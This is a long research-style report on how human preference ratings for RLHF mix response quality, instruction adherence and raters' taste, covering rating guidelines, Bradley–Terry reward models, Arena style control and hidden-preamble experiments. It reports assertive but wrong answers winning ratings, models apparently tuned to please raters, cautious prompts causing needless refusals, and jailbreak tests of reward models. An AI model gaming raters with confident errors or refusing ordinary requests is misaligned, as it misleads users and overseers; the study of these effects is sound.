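# Separating response quality from instruction-following strategy in human preference ratings

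## What a rater sees and what one score may record

Human preference ratings are people's judgements of responses from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use the ratings to compare models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards responses that people rate highly. Most raters give each response a single overall verdict. But many models are instructed to respond in a particular way, such as cautiously, with authority, by refusing, or by asking a question first. A rater may score such a response highly because it is good, because it follows the instruction, or because they like that way of responding.

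### How people rate responses

A rater starts from a user prompt, the message somebody typed to the model. There may also be a system prompt, which tells the model how the developer wants it to behave and which the chatbot's users normally never see. The model writes one or more responses, and the rater, usually a contractor, gives an overall score or makes a pairwise choice. An overall score is one number for a whole response, usually on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. In a pairwise choice, the rater picks the better of two responses.

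The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a sample five-point scale whose top score means "correct, clear, and notably helpful", so one number combines three properties even before instruction-following is considered. Pairwise interfaces often ask raters how much better the preferred response is. An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale for this, which ruled out ties because it had no midpoint, but the training stage kept only which response was preferred. The preferred response may still be incorrect, because raters only have to judge it better than the alternative.

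*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, gives the fullest public account of the process. The team collected judgements from over 6,400 people on more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Two different models answered each prompt, and three to five people judged each pair. Under the guidelines, a rater scores both responses from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, verbosity, and overall helpfulness. The rater then picks one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declares neither valid, and writes down reasons. The team kept the three grades that agreed most for each pair, and dropped the pair if those were more than two steps apart. Otherwise it averaged the three grades and rounded the result, reducing each rater's ten scores and written reasons to one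 integer per pair.

That integer goes to a reward model: a model that developers train on human ratings to predict them, and whose output they then use to train a language model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) sets out the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example responses. Human comparisons then train the reward model to assign a single number, r(x, y), to a response y given a prompt x. Finally the developers adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers y to another response y′:

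$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice, and the data seldom include one. A typical dataset holds prompts, responses, a label for the preferred response and perhaps a time. It may not record whether the rater saw everything the model saw.

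### Strategy, execution quality and adherence

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day, and the system prompt tells the model to be cautious. One response gives the standard maximum of 4 grams in 24 hours, adds that people with liver disease or a low body weight may need less, warns that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and recommends asking a pharmacist. A second response gives the same warnings in the same careful tone but puts the maximum at 6 grams, which can damage the liver.

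The strategy is the way of responding that the instruction tells the model to adopt, which here is caution for both responses. Execution quality is how well a response carries out its strategy, including whether it is correct, complete and clear. It is high for the 4-gram response and low for the 6-gram one. Adherence is how far a response does what its instruction asked. The two responses adhere about equally, since both hedge and both send the user to a pharmacist. A reply of only "Four grams" would be correct and clear, though thin, but it would ignore the instruction.

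How cleanly adherence and quality separate depends on the wording of the instruction. The definitions above treat "be cautious" as an instruction about manner, so the 6-gram response can follow it while overstating the safe dose by half. If "be cautious" means "avoid causing harm", that response fails on adherence as well as on quality. A model can follow an instruction to use short words whether its answer is right or wrong, but following "check your facts" is nearly the same as answering well.

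### Two meanings of "the rater tracks the strategy"

If cautious responses score higher than others, saying that raters track the strategy could mean two different things. Which one is possible depends on what the rater could see.

A rater who sees the instruction can reward a response for following it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta had annotators write system prompts, converse with the model, and judge how consistently it followed them. One of those prompts sets up a cheerful meal planner for a family of seven that must ask for approval before it provides a grocery list. The annotator who wrote it knows that the model is supposed to ask. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), includes a sample prompt for a chatbot named Marv that answers reluctantly and sarcastically. Marv's reply to a question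 about pounds and kilograms would just seem rude to a rater who saw nothing else, but a rater who had read the whole prompt could mark it as right.

Raters who cannot see the instruction cannot reward a response for following it; they can only judge whether they like its manner. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024), a study of responses meant for listening, researchers used system prompts to vary how well the responses suited speech. Raters heard only the user prompt and the two responses, so the resulting 20,000 choices record what people enjoy hearing, as the researchers intended. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) also concealed instructions, but to test whether an assertive tone distorts people's ratings.

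A rater who sees the instruction "be cautious" may favour a cautious response because it follows the instruction, because the rater likes caution, or both, and a single score does not separate these motives. Hiding the instruction leaves only the second motive, or nearly so, since a response can still mention that it was told to be careful. In some studies, raters can see the instruction but may not look at it. *PADMÉ* (2026), a project on evaluating AI agents, lets raters click to open the policy that the agent had to follow, but according to the guidelines they will not need it for most pairs. Some judgements in such a dataset come from raters who knew the instruction and others from raters who did not, and researchers cannot separate them afterwards unless the interface logs the clicks.

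Refusals show how far the effect can reach. Among the boxes that a rater can tick under correctness in the *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines is "Contains unwarranted refusal". Suppose a system prompt forbids the model to discuss doses, and the model politely declines the paracetamol question. A rater who knows of the ban has good reason to leave the box empty. One who does not will probably tick it and take points off. The words of the response are identical, and the disagreement turns up as a difference in correctness, an axis that looks as if it had nothing to do with manner. Asking a question first gets friendlier treatment: the same guidelines let raters assume that the conversation will go on, because a clarifying question is sometimes the best response. (The paracetamol example itself would never have reached a score on that project. Raters flag and skip requests for medical advice.)

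### When following the instruction counts as quality

So far adherence has stood outside quality. Many guidelines put it inside. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, needed human ratings to test a way of making a model's responses more varied without making them worse. Four computer science students saw six responses to each instruction and rated the quality of each from 1 to 5. The appendix tells them what to consider, in order of importance:

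- fluency, meaning natural language without errors or gibberish
- relevance, which asks "Does the response correctly address the given instruction?"
- substance, meaning whether the response is meaningful, insightful or interesting

The descriptions of the marks also refer to instruction following. A response at 1 "fails to follow the instruction", and one at 5 follows it well. A student who gives a low mark to a response that ignores its instruction has therefore used the scale properly. The scale has no separate measure of quality that instruction following could contaminate.

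The list, however, has no separate item for factual accuracy. Raters have to consider it under the word "correctly", or perhaps under substance. The 6-gram response is fluent, on topic and full of sensible warnings, so a rater who did not look up the dose could honestly give it a 5.

Other projects draw the boundary differently. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had annotators choose the response that better satisfied the prompt, with instruction following listed alongside completeness, coherence, factuality, helpfulness and writing quality. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), "Relevance & Instruction Following" is one of three dimensions of general quality. NVIDIA's guidelines include instruction following in correctness and, for ranking, put it ahead of factual accuracy. Taken literally, that order would favour the cautious 6-gram response over a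 blunt "Four grams" when the rater can see the instruction. However, raters should also weigh the overall impact of mistakes under the guidelines, and a dangerous dose surely outweighs a missing caveat, so two careful raters could prefer different responses and both justify their choice from the guidelines.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) is at the far end. Its raters read a description of an imagined user and judged which of two answers to a coding request served that person better. Under their instructions, correctness was not the criterion. By that standard, the two cautious paracetamol responses would roughly tie.

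The word "instruction" also means different things in these documents. In a quality guideline it generally means the user's request, which every rater sees. But the strategy may be in a system prompt that no rater sees. Raters then judge "follows the instruction" by the request alone, so a model that hedges on a plain question because the developer told it to can lose marks for relevance.

Whether a score measures quality or adherence therefore depends partly on how the rating guideline defines quality. This report defines execution quality to exclude adherence. That is a choice about what to ask raters, so those who followed a broader definition made no mistake. Whether people can rate the two separately when given a scale for each is an empirical question.

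The guideline also doesn't determine what raters actually do. The textbook lists as an open question whether professional raters follow the preferences they are told to apply or their own values. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from an earlier NVIDIA project whose guidelines stressed substance, offers some evidence. A language model classified the reasons raters had written for their choices, and only 5.9% mentioned style. The researchers took this as a sign that the guidance had worked, and it may have. But raters who know that style should not count have an incentive to write about something else, and a person put off by a hedging tone can honestly call the response unclear. The written reasons are therefore better evidence of what raters considered a good reason than of what influenced their choices.

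### Where the difference matters

Someone who only wants to know which of two finished chatbots customers prefer can leave quality, adherence and taste mixed together, because customers will mix them too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes close to this case. Participants used a five-point scale to show which answer they would rather receive. The instructions were worded to avoid presenting a more personalised answer as better, because the study was meant to measure whether participants liked personalisation.

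The mixture causes problems when a developer has a narrower question, such as whether a cautious or an authoritative assistant suits people better. The developer needs to know the strategy effect, which is the change in ratings that the strategy itself causes when execution quality is equal. If the authoritative responses contain fewer errors, or if the model follows one instruction more faithfully than the other, the gap between the two average scores also includes those differences.

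Comparing models under the same strategy raises a different problem. Suppose two models are both instructed to be cautious and only one follows the instruction. Raters who see the instruction can reward the model that followed it. Raters who do not see it, and who find hedging tiresome, may well prefer the other model. A developer who needed caution would then choose the wrong model, even though the ratings were sincere.

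In training, what the reward model r(x, y) can learn about caution depends on whether x includes the system prompt and whether the raters saw it. If raters and reward model are both given the system prompt, the reward model can learn to score caution highly only where the prompt calls for it. Meta's annotators supplied data of this kind, which Meta used for reward modelling. If neither is given it, the reward model can learn only how much people like caution in response to a given user prompt. If only the raters are given it, high ratings for following an instruction to be cautious look like a general preference for caution, and the language model may learn to hedge regardless of its instructions.

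Experiments on what raters see before they choose are rare. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports one, although it varied background information, not the model's instruction. When annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, their choices raised the score of the resulting reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on the task, the desired attributes and annotation guidelines, and 3.2 points when they could consult search engines and other language models as well. The same people labelled a different batch of data under each condition, and the batches alone could produce differences of up to 0.6 points. The 0.7-point difference between the first two conditions barely exceeds that margin, but the gain from the full set of tools is much larger.

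## Why one score cannot separate quality from strategy

A developer looking for the strategy effect usually starts with the average scores of the authoritative responses and the cautious ones. Writing a score as a sum of separate contributions makes it easier to see what those averages contain.

### A score as a sum

Let R<sub>ij</sub> be the score that rater j gives to response i:

$$R_{ij} = m + aQ_i + bA_i + cS_i + l_j + e_{ij}$$

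- m is a baseline, the score that an average rater gives when the other terms are zero.
- Q is the execution quality of the response, and a is the number of points that one unit of quality adds.
- A is its adherence, and b is the number of points that one unit of adherence adds. When raters cannot see the instruction, b is zero or close to it.
- S is the strategy, coded here as 1 for authoritative and 0 for cautious. The strategy effect, in points, is c. If raters preferred caution, c would be negative.
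- l is the rater's leniency, meaning how far that person's scores run above or below other people's scores for the same responses.
- e is error, which covers everything else, such as tiredness or a misread sentence.

The researcher records R and knows S, having written the instruction. Q and A stay unknown unless somebody measures them separately.

The model assumes that errors cancel out over many ratings, which they may not. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined existing ratings of harmful content and found that removing the least consistent raters moved the mean by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The model also gives every rater the same a, b and c, and applies the same c to every prompt, although people may welcome caution about medicines and resent it about films. Relaxing these assumptions adds unknowns, which makes the terms harder to separate.

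### Two explanations for a one-point gap

Suppose authoritative responses average 4.0 and cautious ones 3.0. The same raters scored both, so the baseline and their leniency cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. With enough ratings the errors roughly cancel too, which leaves

$$4.0 - 3.0 = a\,\Delta Q + b\,\Delta A + c$$

where ΔQ and ΔA are the average differences in quality and adherence between the two sets of responses. To keep the example simple, let the instruction be hidden, so that b is zero, and measure quality in units worth one point each, so that a is 1. The equation is now 1.0 = ΔQ + c.

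One explanation is that the responses are equally good and raters dislike caution, so ΔQ is 0 and c is 1. Another is that raters don't mind caution, but the cautious instruction made the responses one point worse, perhaps because the model left out the dose or made it hard to find among warnings. In that case, ΔQ is 1 and c is 0. Any other pair of numbers that adds up to 1 also fits. The authoritative responses could even contain errors that make them half a point worse, and still score one point higher because of a strategy effect of 1.5 points.

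A developer would act differently in each case. If raters merely dislike caution, the developer has to decide whether to accept lower scores for the sake of safety. If the instruction made the responses worse, the developer should rewrite the instruction. If the authoritative responses contain more errors, choosing the strategy with the higher average would make the product worse.

Adding more raters does not separate ΔQ from c. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the ratings are independent, 100 ratings per strategy put the true gap between about 0.7 and 1.3, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 per strategy, the range shrinks to between 0.97 and 1.03. The extra ratings give a more precise estimate of the sum of ΔQ and c, but not of how much each contributes. Statisticians call c *non-identifiable* in this case because even unlimited data of this kind would be compatible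 with many values of it. More prompts would average out random variation in response quality, but not a loss of quality that the instruction causes repeatedly.

Pairwise choices leave the same gap. Because one person judges both responses, the baseline and that person's leniency drop out. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward between responses y and y′ becomes

$$r(y) - r(y') = a(Q-Q') + b(A-A') + c(S-S')$$

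A difference of 1 on this scale means raters choose the authoritative response 73% of the time. That difference could come entirely from quality, entirely from taste, or from both.

If raters can see the instruction, how well the response follows it is a third unknown. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo faced a similar ambiguity in their assertiveness experiment, because an instruction about tone can also change how many errors a model makes. Separating the unknowns requires either an independent measure of quality or a design that varies one unknown at a time, for instance by changing the instruction while keeping the response the same.

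### What regression can adjust for

Researchers often have to work with existing ratings from a study they cannot redesign. They then use regression, which estimates how scores or choices vary with several measured features at once. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous language models and vote for one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which estimates one strength, β, for each language model, and ranks the language models by β.

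LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group behind the site, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds the differences in style between the two responses to the formula:

$$P(\text{left response wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_{\text{left}} - \beta_{\text{right}} + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

The four z terms measure how the two responses differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each is the difference between the two responses divided by their total, then normalised. The division makes a gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) count for much more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens than between responses of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the strengths β and the style coefficients γ together. The adjusted ranking uses only β, so it estimates how the models would compare if their responses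 were equally long and formatted alike.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A coefficient of 0.249 means that a response one unit longer on the normalised scale would win about 56% of otherwise even contests. That small advantage, repeated over many votes, was enough to move some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
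|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The coefficients also depend on what else the regression includes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Responses with lists tend to be longer, so the higher coefficient included some of the effect of length. An unmeasured difference in quality can inflate a style coefficient in the same way.

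In 2025 Arena, as the site is now called, extended the method to emoji and tone, using a language model to sort responses into five tones from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The Meta model's fall is plausible because Arena described that version as customised to optimise for human preference, in a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025).

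Arena still uses style control, though not everywhere. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena returned its ranking of models that search the web to ordinary Bradley–Terry by default, because style affected those votes differently. Style effects can also differ in legal work, where the usual preference for longer responses can reverse. In 2026 Arena released its past text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment. A third-party page, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, labels the adjusted version the default view of the text ranking in October 2026.

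The changelog also describes a newer use of the same technique. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. In May Arena added a term to adjust for each bias. Adjusting for position makes sense because a response's place on the screen doesn't affect its quality. The case for adjusting for company is less clear, because a model from the same company may continue the conversation more smoothly.

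### When the adjusted feature is part of quality

Regression can remove the association between a feature and people's choices. But the association may exist because the feature sways raters, or because responses with that feature are better. For a single feature in the additive model, the estimated coefficient is

$$\hat\gamma = \gamma + a\delta$$

where γ is the feature's own effect on raters and δ is the amount of quality that comes with one more unit of the feature. The regression supplies the sum. Subtracting all of it gives a fair comparison of quality only if δ is zero.

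Suppose each useful warning in a medical response adds 20 words and 0.2 points of quality, and raters do not care about length itself. A regression of scores on length gives a coefficient of 0.01 points per word. A response with five more warnings than another is 100 words longer and deserves one more point, but adjusting for length subtracts that point. If the extra 100 words are padding instead, and raters reward padding at 0.01 points per word, the coefficient is the same and subtracting the point is correct. An analyst who has only scores and word counts cannot tell these two situations apart.

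Adjusting for tone is even riskier in a study of strategies, because tone is largely what defines each strategy. In the invented example, a variable that marks each response as cautious or authoritative would absorb the whole difference between 4.0 and 3.0, making the adjusted averages equal. That is correct if raters merely dislike caution, but it hides a full-point drop in quality if the instruction made the responses worse. A finer measure, such as the number of hedging phrases, helps only if it varies within each strategy, and even then responses that hedge more may differ in other ways.

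LMSYS acknowledges this difficulty, giving the example that setting out reasoning step by step may make a response both longer and better. It proposed randomised trials as the next step.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that, on a similar leaderboard, responses 2,000 tokens longer than their rival won 67% of the time, and responses 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer the response that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate a longer wait with deeper thought, and adjusts for loading time along with length and formatting. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which does extra computation before it responds, from second place to seventh. Yet in direct comparisons between Claude models, the thinking versions beat the ordinary ones on harder prompts. The extra computation that causes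 the wait probably improves responses to those prompts, so the adjustment may penalise models for being better as well as for being slow.

The adjustment for formatting on the same leaderboard is easier to defend. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not reliably format their responses when Scale AI called them through OpenAI's API, and o3 rose from ninth to fifth after the adjustment. Much of its disadvantage seems to have come from how its responses were formatted. But a numbered list can make steps easier to follow, and clarity is part of execution quality.

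Tone can also be part of following an instruction. In Arena's analysis, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which a simple taste for enthusiasm would not explain. Arena's likely explanation is that some users ask the chatbot to insult them for fun. A rude response to "Roast me" does what the user asked, so correcting for tone without considering the prompt would remove some of the credit the response earned.

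Style control therefore works best for features that everyone agrees are irrelevant to quality. Length, tone and caution can be part of what makes a response good, so the analyst first has to decide how much each should count towards quality, and cannot determine that from the votes.

### What a reward model inherits

A reward model learns from the same mixed judgements, and raters may also differ in what they are judging. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater can be perfectly consistent, so repeating the questions would not reveal this difference. In the additive model, these raters have different weights a, b and c.

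*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples are a rater's private criterion and a system prompt that only the rater sees. The paper proves that standard Bradley–Terry training combines judgements across hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

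An invented case shows how this differs from averaging scores. Three responses answer the question about the daily limit for paracetamol. One is authoritative and gives the dangerous figure of 6 grams, one is cautious and gives the correct 4 grams, and one is a refusal. Of the raters, 60% judge by manner and 40% by accuracy. If they gave scores, the scores would be these:

| Response | Manner raters (60%) | Accuracy raters (40%) | Mean score | Borda count, first two responses only | Borda count, all three |
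|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative, wrong dose | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious, right dose | 3.5 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 40% | 70% |
| Refusal | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | – | 20% |

If the data contain only the first two responses, the reward model ranks the authoritative one higher, despite its wrong dose, because 60% of raters choose it. Pairwise choices do not record that the manner raters barely care while the accuracy raters care a great deal. Adding the refusal reverses the order, although no rater has changed their mind about the first two responses. Everyone prefers the cautious response to the refusal, so its average win rate rises from 40% to 70%. The authoritative response stays at 60%, because the accuracy raters prefer a refusal to a dangerous dose.

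A reward model trained to predict numerical scores by least squares would learn the means and rank the cautious response first in both cases. The means reflect how strongly raters feel, but they don't isolate accuracy. If 90% of the raters judged by manner, the response with the wrong dose would also have the higher mean, 3.70 to 3.65.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the two methods agree when hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response. Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses in the same order as their average value to raters. Strategies are likely to violate that condition, because people disagree far more about a refusal than about a plain correct answer. They prove that outside such cases, no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, no matter how many comparisons it has.

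One test of this effect used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Merging the two sets hides which question each rater answered. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% for a reward model trained only on the helpfulness choices, 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness choices, and 25.1% for one trained on both. On ordinary requests, the harmlessness-only model picked the more helpful response only 49.5% of the time, about as often as chance. The combined model did so 68.2% of the time, but nobody had chosen how it traded helpfulness against harmlessness.

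Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of values for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people judged the response by different standards. In one version of the method, the response itself accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted value on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the merged data. In another version, scoring each response by the low end of its range cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on ordinary requests at 66.2%. The method can thus detect that something is missing from the data, but it can't identify what. A wide range for a cautious response could mean that raters disagree about caution, or that only some of them had seen the instruction.

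Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose supplying the missing context. They note that the best response to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and that people typically agree on only about 65% of pairwise choices when such context is unstated. To test whether reward models use context, they built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which the preferred response to a prompt reverses when the stated context changes. Existing models did better with the context than without it but sometimes failed to use it fully, and training on the new examples improved them considerably. Giving a reward model the system prompt is therefore a sensible first step, but the developer should check that the model's scores change when the prompt does. Raters' private criteria are harder to supply, because in most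 existing datasets nobody asked the raters what they were judging.

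## Ratings of responses written under hidden instructions

Hosking and colleagues had some people give responses an overall score and others identify faults in the same responses, so that they could compare the two. In their first experiment, they looked for the errors that lower the overall score. In their second, they gave language models hidden instructions about tone, which is probably still the most direct test of whether tone changes ratings.

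### Which errors lower an overall score

The first experiment covered three tasks: summarising news articles, describing Amazon products and answering how-to questions. Four models supplied responses: MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct and two sizes of Cohere's Command. Human-written texts for the same tasks brought the total to 900. One group of crowdworkers scored the responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group answered ten yes-or-no questions about errors: whether the response was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, off topic, wrongly formatted or factually wrong, and whether it refused a reasonable request, contradicted itself, misrepresented the request or acted as if it were a person.

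The researchers then used lasso regression, which shrinks weak coefficients to zero, to estimate how many points each error took off the overall score. Refusals lowered the score the most, and factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Four of the ten errors had a weight of zero, but they appeared in fewer than 1% of responses, so the experiment can't show whether raters care about them.

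Factual errors may have a low weight because raters did not mind them or did not notice them. Mistakes in the error labels would also pull the weight towards zero, and crowdworkers found factual errors the hardest to label. Their chance-corrected agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Refusals may therefore carry the largest weight partly because they are easy to notice.

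To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers showed some responses under the wrong prompt. Raters scored these lower than the response beside them more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the misplaced responses more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though the change of prompt didn't make them less true and raters had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which raters who already thought a response was bad expected to find errors in it.

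The people who checked for errors gave an overall score at the end. Their scores were more closely related to almost every type of error than the scores from the group that had never seen the list. Asking people about errors first changes what their overall score measures.

### Four instructions about tone

For the second experiment, the researchers added one of four preambles, or system prompts, to the model's input:

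- The cautious preamble asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" response, as if the model did not know the topic.
- The assertive preamble asked the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well.
- The simple preamble asked for short words and simple language, as if for a child.
- The complex preamble asked for long words and technical terms, as if from an expert.

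They chose the wording by trial and error, aiming to change the tone clearly without losing too much quality. A baseline condition had no preamble. They added Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat to the four earlier models, and the five models generated 1,500 responses. Raters saw the user's prompt and the responses but not the preamble. One group gave overall scores, a second checked for seven of the ten errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity from 1 to 5.

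The third group's ratings confirmed that the preambles changed the tone as intended, although simple responses also came across as less assertive. Cautious responses received the lowest overall scores, while assertive and complex ones scored slightly above the baseline. Overall scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation with complexity matters for projects that try to keep complexity out of their ratings. Under the *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines by Wang and colleagues, for example, complexity should usually have no direct effect on the ranking.

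Besides changing the tone, the cautious preamble raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, Command 52B without a preamble gave a recipe. With the cautious preamble, it said it did not know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. Llama 2 with the same preamble gave no recipe and suggested asking a licensed distiller. A rater who marks these responses down may simply want the recipe and have no objection to caution.

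### Errors in assertive text

A preamble might change how many errors a model actually makes, so the three researchers checked 300 responses for each error type themselves and treated their labels as expert judgements. The table compares the two sets of error rates, excluding refusals.

| Preamble | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents request: crowdworkers | Misrepresents request: researchers |
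|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones, while the researchers found more. Even if assertive responses contained more errors to miss, that would not explain the difference. For responses written without a preamble, crowdworkers reported errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate. At that ratio, they would have reported errors in about 5% of assertive responses and under 3% of cautious ones, rather than the 2.2% and 7.1% they did report.

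Tone therefore seems to affect judgements of fact. The paper concludes that people trust assertive text and overlook its errors, which fits the figures for assertive responses well. The figures for cautious responses are harder to interpret, because the totals don't show whether crowdworkers caught more of the real errors or marked correct but hesitant statements as wrong.

The researchers' own figures are based on few responses because the 300 were spread over five conditions. Their percentages correspond to 14 factual errors in 57 assertive responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The 95% confidence interval for that 12-point difference runs from about −3 to 27 points. The preambles probably changed the true error rate. The researchers noticed that cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

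The checkers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Even a checker who did not know the preamble could often guess it from the tone. If the checkers looked harder for errors in assertive responses, they exaggerated the gap. But only a large bias could reverse the finding, because the crowdworkers' error rates can be right only if assertive responses had less than a third as many factual errors as cautious ones.

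The researchers instructed the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and paid them 60 pence per pair of responses. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes, little time to check two responses for seven kinds of error. Trained raters with more time might be harder to sway, and the researchers recommend using them.

### What the correlation with assertiveness can support

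The correlation of 0.68 is weaker evidence that tone sways raters. As the researchers say, people may prefer assertive responses, or they may perceive good responses as assertive. The third group answered the question "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", which makes this problem worse because a persuasive response is usually a good one.

Refusals and response length may also contribute to the correlation between assertiveness and quality. A hesitant refusal scores low on both, which strengthens the correlation even if raters are indifferent to tone. The paper's error analysis excludes refusals, but the paper does not specify whether the correlation does too. Raters also preferred longer responses until they became repetitive, and cautious responses tended to be short.

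In the additive model, the difference in scores between two hidden preambles is roughly aΔQ + c. In this experiment, ΔQ was not zero, because the cautious preamble produced many more refusals and probably fewer factual errors. These changes affect the score in opposite directions, and nobody measured their combined effect, so the size of the strategy effect c remains unknown. The mismatch in reported errors is better evidence that tone itself matters, but it concerns error labels, and a different group of people gave the overall scores.

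The researchers also suggest, tentatively, that RLHF may have increased Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality. At the same quality score, raters found Llama 2 more assertive than the other models and Command 52B less so. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, whereas Cohere had only fine-tuned Command on preference scores. But the two models differed in many other ways. Llama 2's prompt template, for example, included a standing instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe, while Command's template is undisclosed. Two of the three researchers worked for Cohere, so the comparison, which favours Command, is worth repeating elsewhere. The researchers propose training one base model both ways, which would be a fair test.

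### Evidence since 2023

Hosking and colleagues presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, but all five models date from 2023 or earlier. No published study appears to have repeated the four-preamble experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The 24% refusal rate in particular may not apply to current models.

Later work supports the narrower point that people overlook errors in text that is otherwise good. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) studied datasets in which people had judged whether summaries were faithful to their source. A summary should fail if even one sentence lacks support, but the human labels correlated better with the average faithfulness of the sentences, as judged by five language models, than with that rule. A manual check confirmed that many summaries labelled faithful contained factual errors.

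*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) summarises a more direct test of polish against accuracy by Wu and Aji. Both people and language models rated fluent responses with factual errors higher than correct responses that were short or ungrammatical. Accuracy cannot explain this preference, but execution quality still might, because it includes grammar and completeness.

Two studies provide less direct evidence. In *RSI Arena* (2026), adjusting for style narrowed the spread of human ratings among ten models from 365 to 208 points. The three lowest-rated models often gave short answers, so the adjustment may have removed some real differences in quality. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their recorded preference for the opposite one. If preferences are that weakly held, a small difference in tone could decide many close choices.

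### Refusing and partly complying

Refusals had the largest effect on scores in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, but that experiment treated all refusals alike. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared full compliance with four ways of withholding an answer. GPT-4o wrote all five responses to each of 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" In *partial compliance*, the model gives vague general information without mentioning that it is withholding anything.

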